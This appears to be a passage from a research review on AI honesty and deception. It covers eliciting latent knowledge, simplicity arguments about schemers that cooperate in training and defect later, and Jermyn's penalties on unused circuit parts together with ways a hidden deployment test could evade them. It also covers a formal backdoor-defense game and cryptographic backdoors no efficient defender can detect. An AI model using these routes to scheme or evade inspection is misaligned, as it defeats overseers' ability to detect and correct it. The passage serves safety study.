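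He also describes two cases where reuse would fail. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract a dictionary from it. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, it probably includes their mistakes and biases, and the simplest way to reuse it would copy those too. The supposedly honest program would then give the same answers as the mimicking one. So the optimists and Christiano disagree mainly about which last step is shorter, which may depend on how the world model represents people.

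Christiano proposed a remedy that changes how the bits are counted. The program contains both last steps, and the two must agree. Once the honest step specifies how English works, this requirement determines much of how the modelled people use English. The program needs no extra bits to specify that part, and the hope is that this saves at least as many bits as the honest step adds.

Hubinger found that programs could exploit the same saving in other ways. For example, a program could require its world model to predict one part of each training input from another. This requirement might determine most of the world model, including its knowledge of English, and leave almost nothing for the honest step to save.

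One possible fix is to require agreement on every possible question a person could understand, instead of only on the training inputs. However, a model of a person who understands nothing meets this requirement automatically, because there are no questions on which it has to agree. Such a model wouldn't fit the training answers, but it shows that the requirement is so easy to meet that it can't save many bits. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the approach.

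### What feedback on answers can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether engineers can guarantee honesty by giving feedback on a system's answers. It defines an honest answer as the one most probable given the system's own beliefs. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer's verdict will be. These predictions differ when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

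Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. Honesty is therefore not guaranteed under these conditions, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often training would fail.

The theorem doesn't refute the hopeful argument, because a method that favours short programs is not indifferent. But the theorem implies that correct feedback is not enough, and that something else about the training method has to favour the honest system. Optimists think a preference for simplicity does this. Christiano replies that such a preference might favour the imitating program instead.

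Another of their theorems covers training in which the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict. In that case, every system that remains optimal under all changes to its environment simulates the evaluator. Preferring the shortest of these systems can't help, because none of them is honest. A preference for short programs could help only if the honest program were shorter and the preference were strong enough to outweigh its worse training score, as it can be in two-part MDL with a large weight on program length.

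Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the system is right about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. Most of these assumptions make honesty easier to define, so dropping them would probably not make honesty easier to guarantee. The restriction to feedback on behaviour matters more, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future methods could also use feedback based on a network's internal workings.

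### How many bits a deceptive model needs

The human-imitating program follows the same rule during and after training, but a deceptive model does not. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to judge when to stop cooperating, so the premise about an extra test is more plausible for a schemer than for the imitating program.

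Nobody has established how many bits this judgement takes. Carlsmith gives no figure and says only that reasoning about when to defect could plausibly make the program more complex. That reasoning might instead make the same program run for longer. A model that can already plan and knows its own situation in detail could use general reasoning to work out whether it is still in training, without a separate test.

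The simplicity argument for schemers is that their goals can be simpler than an honest model's. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could select whichever takes the fewest bits to specify, while an honest model needs a more specific goal. In Hubinger's version, a model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and only the goal differs between schemers and other models.

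Carlsmith doubts that the difference is large. He estimates that a concept such as honesty takes at most about a million of a large model's trillion parameters, and a schemer needs this concept anyway to fake honesty. Either kind of model then only has to point to a concept it already has. If there are 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to specify one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. He expects the details of this estimate to be tricky.

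Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler program leaves more parameters for other uses. If so, 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. A 100-bit test for the end of training would hardly matter either, so a preference for simplicity would give almost no protection against schemers.

If training instead selects programs with probability proportional to 2^(−L), a program 50 bits shorter is about 10^15 times as likely. A schemer that saves 50 bits on its goal but needs a 100-bit test would be 2^50 times less likely than the honest model. With a 20-bit test, it would be 2^30 times more likely. Which model is favoured would then depend on the length of the test, for which there is no good estimate.

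The 50-bit limit still holds when we add up all possible schemers instead of considering only the simplest one. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, which is 2^50 times the weight of a single goal with a 50-bit pointer.

Carlsmith also points out that if training very strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce schemers that pursue it, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of such predictions. A schemer might also have less reason to fake good behaviour if training would keep simplifying its goal anyway, since faking would then not protect the goal.

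### Counting possible schemers

Other arguments for expecting schemers rest on the claim that many more goals would lead a model to scheme than would not. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw from the space will probably be an X.

Belrose and Pope object to this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that a similar count would predict that neural networks overfit, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail elsewhere than generalise. Yet trained networks often generalise well.

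This objection is convincing against any count that treats all functions or all goals as equally likely. It doesn't apply to a count that weights each program by 2^(−L), but then the conclusion depends on the weights, and it is uncertain how closely gradient descent follows them. Carlsmith also warns against treating the large number of possible schemers as evidence that any particular schemer is simple.

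A defender of counting could reply that engineers had to develop training methods that avoid overfitting, and that they could do so because they can measure overfitting on new questions with known answers. They can't measure honesty this way on questions that nobody can check. The disagreement is therefore about whether the success of ordinary generalisation is a good reason to expect honest models.

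The behaviour of current models doesn't show whether they are honest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger writes that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned", but an honest model, a human-imitating model and a successful schemer could all give the same answers to questions that people can check.

### Penalising parts that training never used

If a deceptive model contains an extra test, engineers might be able to find it by looking for parts that never act during training. In *Training Trace Priors*, Adam Jermyn proposes penalising such parts. He considers a circuit of logic gates, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The engineers record these outputs during training and penalise the circuit if a gate almost always gives the same output.

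This would catch the rule that refuses questions about events after 2026, because the gate that detects later dates outputs 0 on every training question. It would also catch a simple membership filter, because the filter's final gate always outputs "accept" during training.

Jermyn's first version favours gates that output 0 and 1 equally often. But a circuit that classifies animals might reasonably have separate parts for cats and dogs, and the dog part would seldom act if dogs were rare in training. His revised version therefore requires only that each gate output 0 and 1 a minimum number of times each. If the minimum were ten and there were a million training questions, this would still usually penalise a part that handled a one-in-a-million kind of question, even if that part made the model more accurate.

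Jermyn worries most that the test for deployment could move around the circuit. Suppose a network learns to work like an interpreter, with repeated units that each carry out one line of an internal program. If the program contains a loop whose length depends on the question, the test will run in different units on different questions. No single gate would then always give the same result in training, even though the test itself does. Jermyn thinks this would take only a few extra bits, so he expects his penalties to provide only a few bits of protection against deception.

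A commenter on the proposal raised another problem. A circuit could be built as two copies, one with every gate's output reversed, and choose at random which copy to use. Every gate would then output 0 half the time, whatever the circuit computes. Jermyn replied that this doubles the circuit's size, so a penalty on size would discourage it, and that he is more concerned about tricks that add less to the size.

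The same commenter argued that the penalty could interfere with ordinary learning. A randomly initialised network has uneven outputs, so training might first have to find a scrambled arrangement that satisfies the penalty. Honest and deceptive networks would both have to do this, so the penalty would no longer distinguish them. This objection is stronger against the first version than against the revised one, which allows uneven outputs.

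Another commenter suggested using weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights unless they help with training. Jermyn replied that if the test moves around, the weights that carry it out may also do useful work. The commenter doubted this, because weight decay would also act on the machinery that moves the test.

A more basic objection is that deception may not need any unused parts. Suppose a model trains only on sums of two single digits in ascending order, such as 2 + 5, and later gives the right answer to 10 + 2. It may have answered this new question with the same parts it used in training. Deceptive behaviour could similarly come from ordinary reasoning applied to a new situation. The human-imitating program can also use the same parts for every question, so Jermyn's penalty would not detect it.

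### A game with one altered answer

A defender could check each answer as the model gives it, instead of looking for unused parts. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach as a game. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Earlier work used cryptography to create backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model can find, so the game gives the defender a particular input to judge.

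The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f, from a known class of functions that answer yes or no. A random draw from the distribution then selects the trigger. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a function f\* from the same class that gives the opposite answer to f on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share τ of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must say which. The defender has the function's full description and can see its answers on as many random inputs as needed.

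The result depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. There are 2^d patterns on d inputs and at most 2^L programs of L bits or fewer, so the VC dimension of those programs is at most L. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of losing is within a constant factor of d × τ, up to a maximum of one half. For programs of up to a million bits, the defender will therefore almost always win if τ is far below one in a million.

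The defender trains new models on the suspect function's answers and lets them vote. Suppose d is 1,000 and τ is one in ten million. If each new model trains on about a million random inputs, there is at most a 10% chance that its training set contains an input on which f and f\* differ. A model whose training set contains no such input predicts f's answer to a random input with an average error of at most 0.1%. With enough models, the majority correctly predicts f's answer to the given input in more than 99.7% of games. If the suspect function's answer differs from the majority's, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger.

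This defence fails when the class is too flexible for the number of altered answers. The attacker can choose d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, pick one of these patterns at random and reverse the answer on the trigger. Both the original and altered functions then look random, so the defender can only guess.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the defence could fail even for a simple class, such as functions that return "yes" for exactly one input, whose VC dimension is 1. The attacker could choose an f that returns "yes" only for the trigger and an f\* that returns "yes" only for another random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would receive a random function from the class and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than chance.

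The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the result to deceptive models. The honest model corresponds to f, the deceptive one to f\*, and the trigger is a situation where the deceptive model stops cooperating. If the two models often differed on training inputs, training would probably remove the deceptive behaviour. So it is reasonable to assume that τ is small compared with 1/d, which is when the defender can win.

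But a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, so it isn't random. A random trigger of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 bits to specify, and new models that never see it are very unlikely to learn the same exception. A trigger such as "training has ended" may have a short description, so new models could learn to defect in the same situation. ARC also warns that training a new model from scratch could reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive, and that many methods for favouring simpler or more typical models may favour deception. The defence therefore depends on deceptive models defecting in situations that independently trained models would treat normally.

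Limited computing time is a further problem. Any efficiently learnable class of functions also has an efficient defence, and some classes are easier to defend than to learn. Defending a small decision tree with uniformly distributed inputs, for example, takes only about as long as running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can alter a single answer of a Boolean circuit, which can express about as much as a neural network, so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance.

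The attacker's construction uses a secret key, and anyone with the key could easily detect the change. ARC suggests that engineers may have a similar advantage with a real model, because they can observe its entire training process as well as the finished network.
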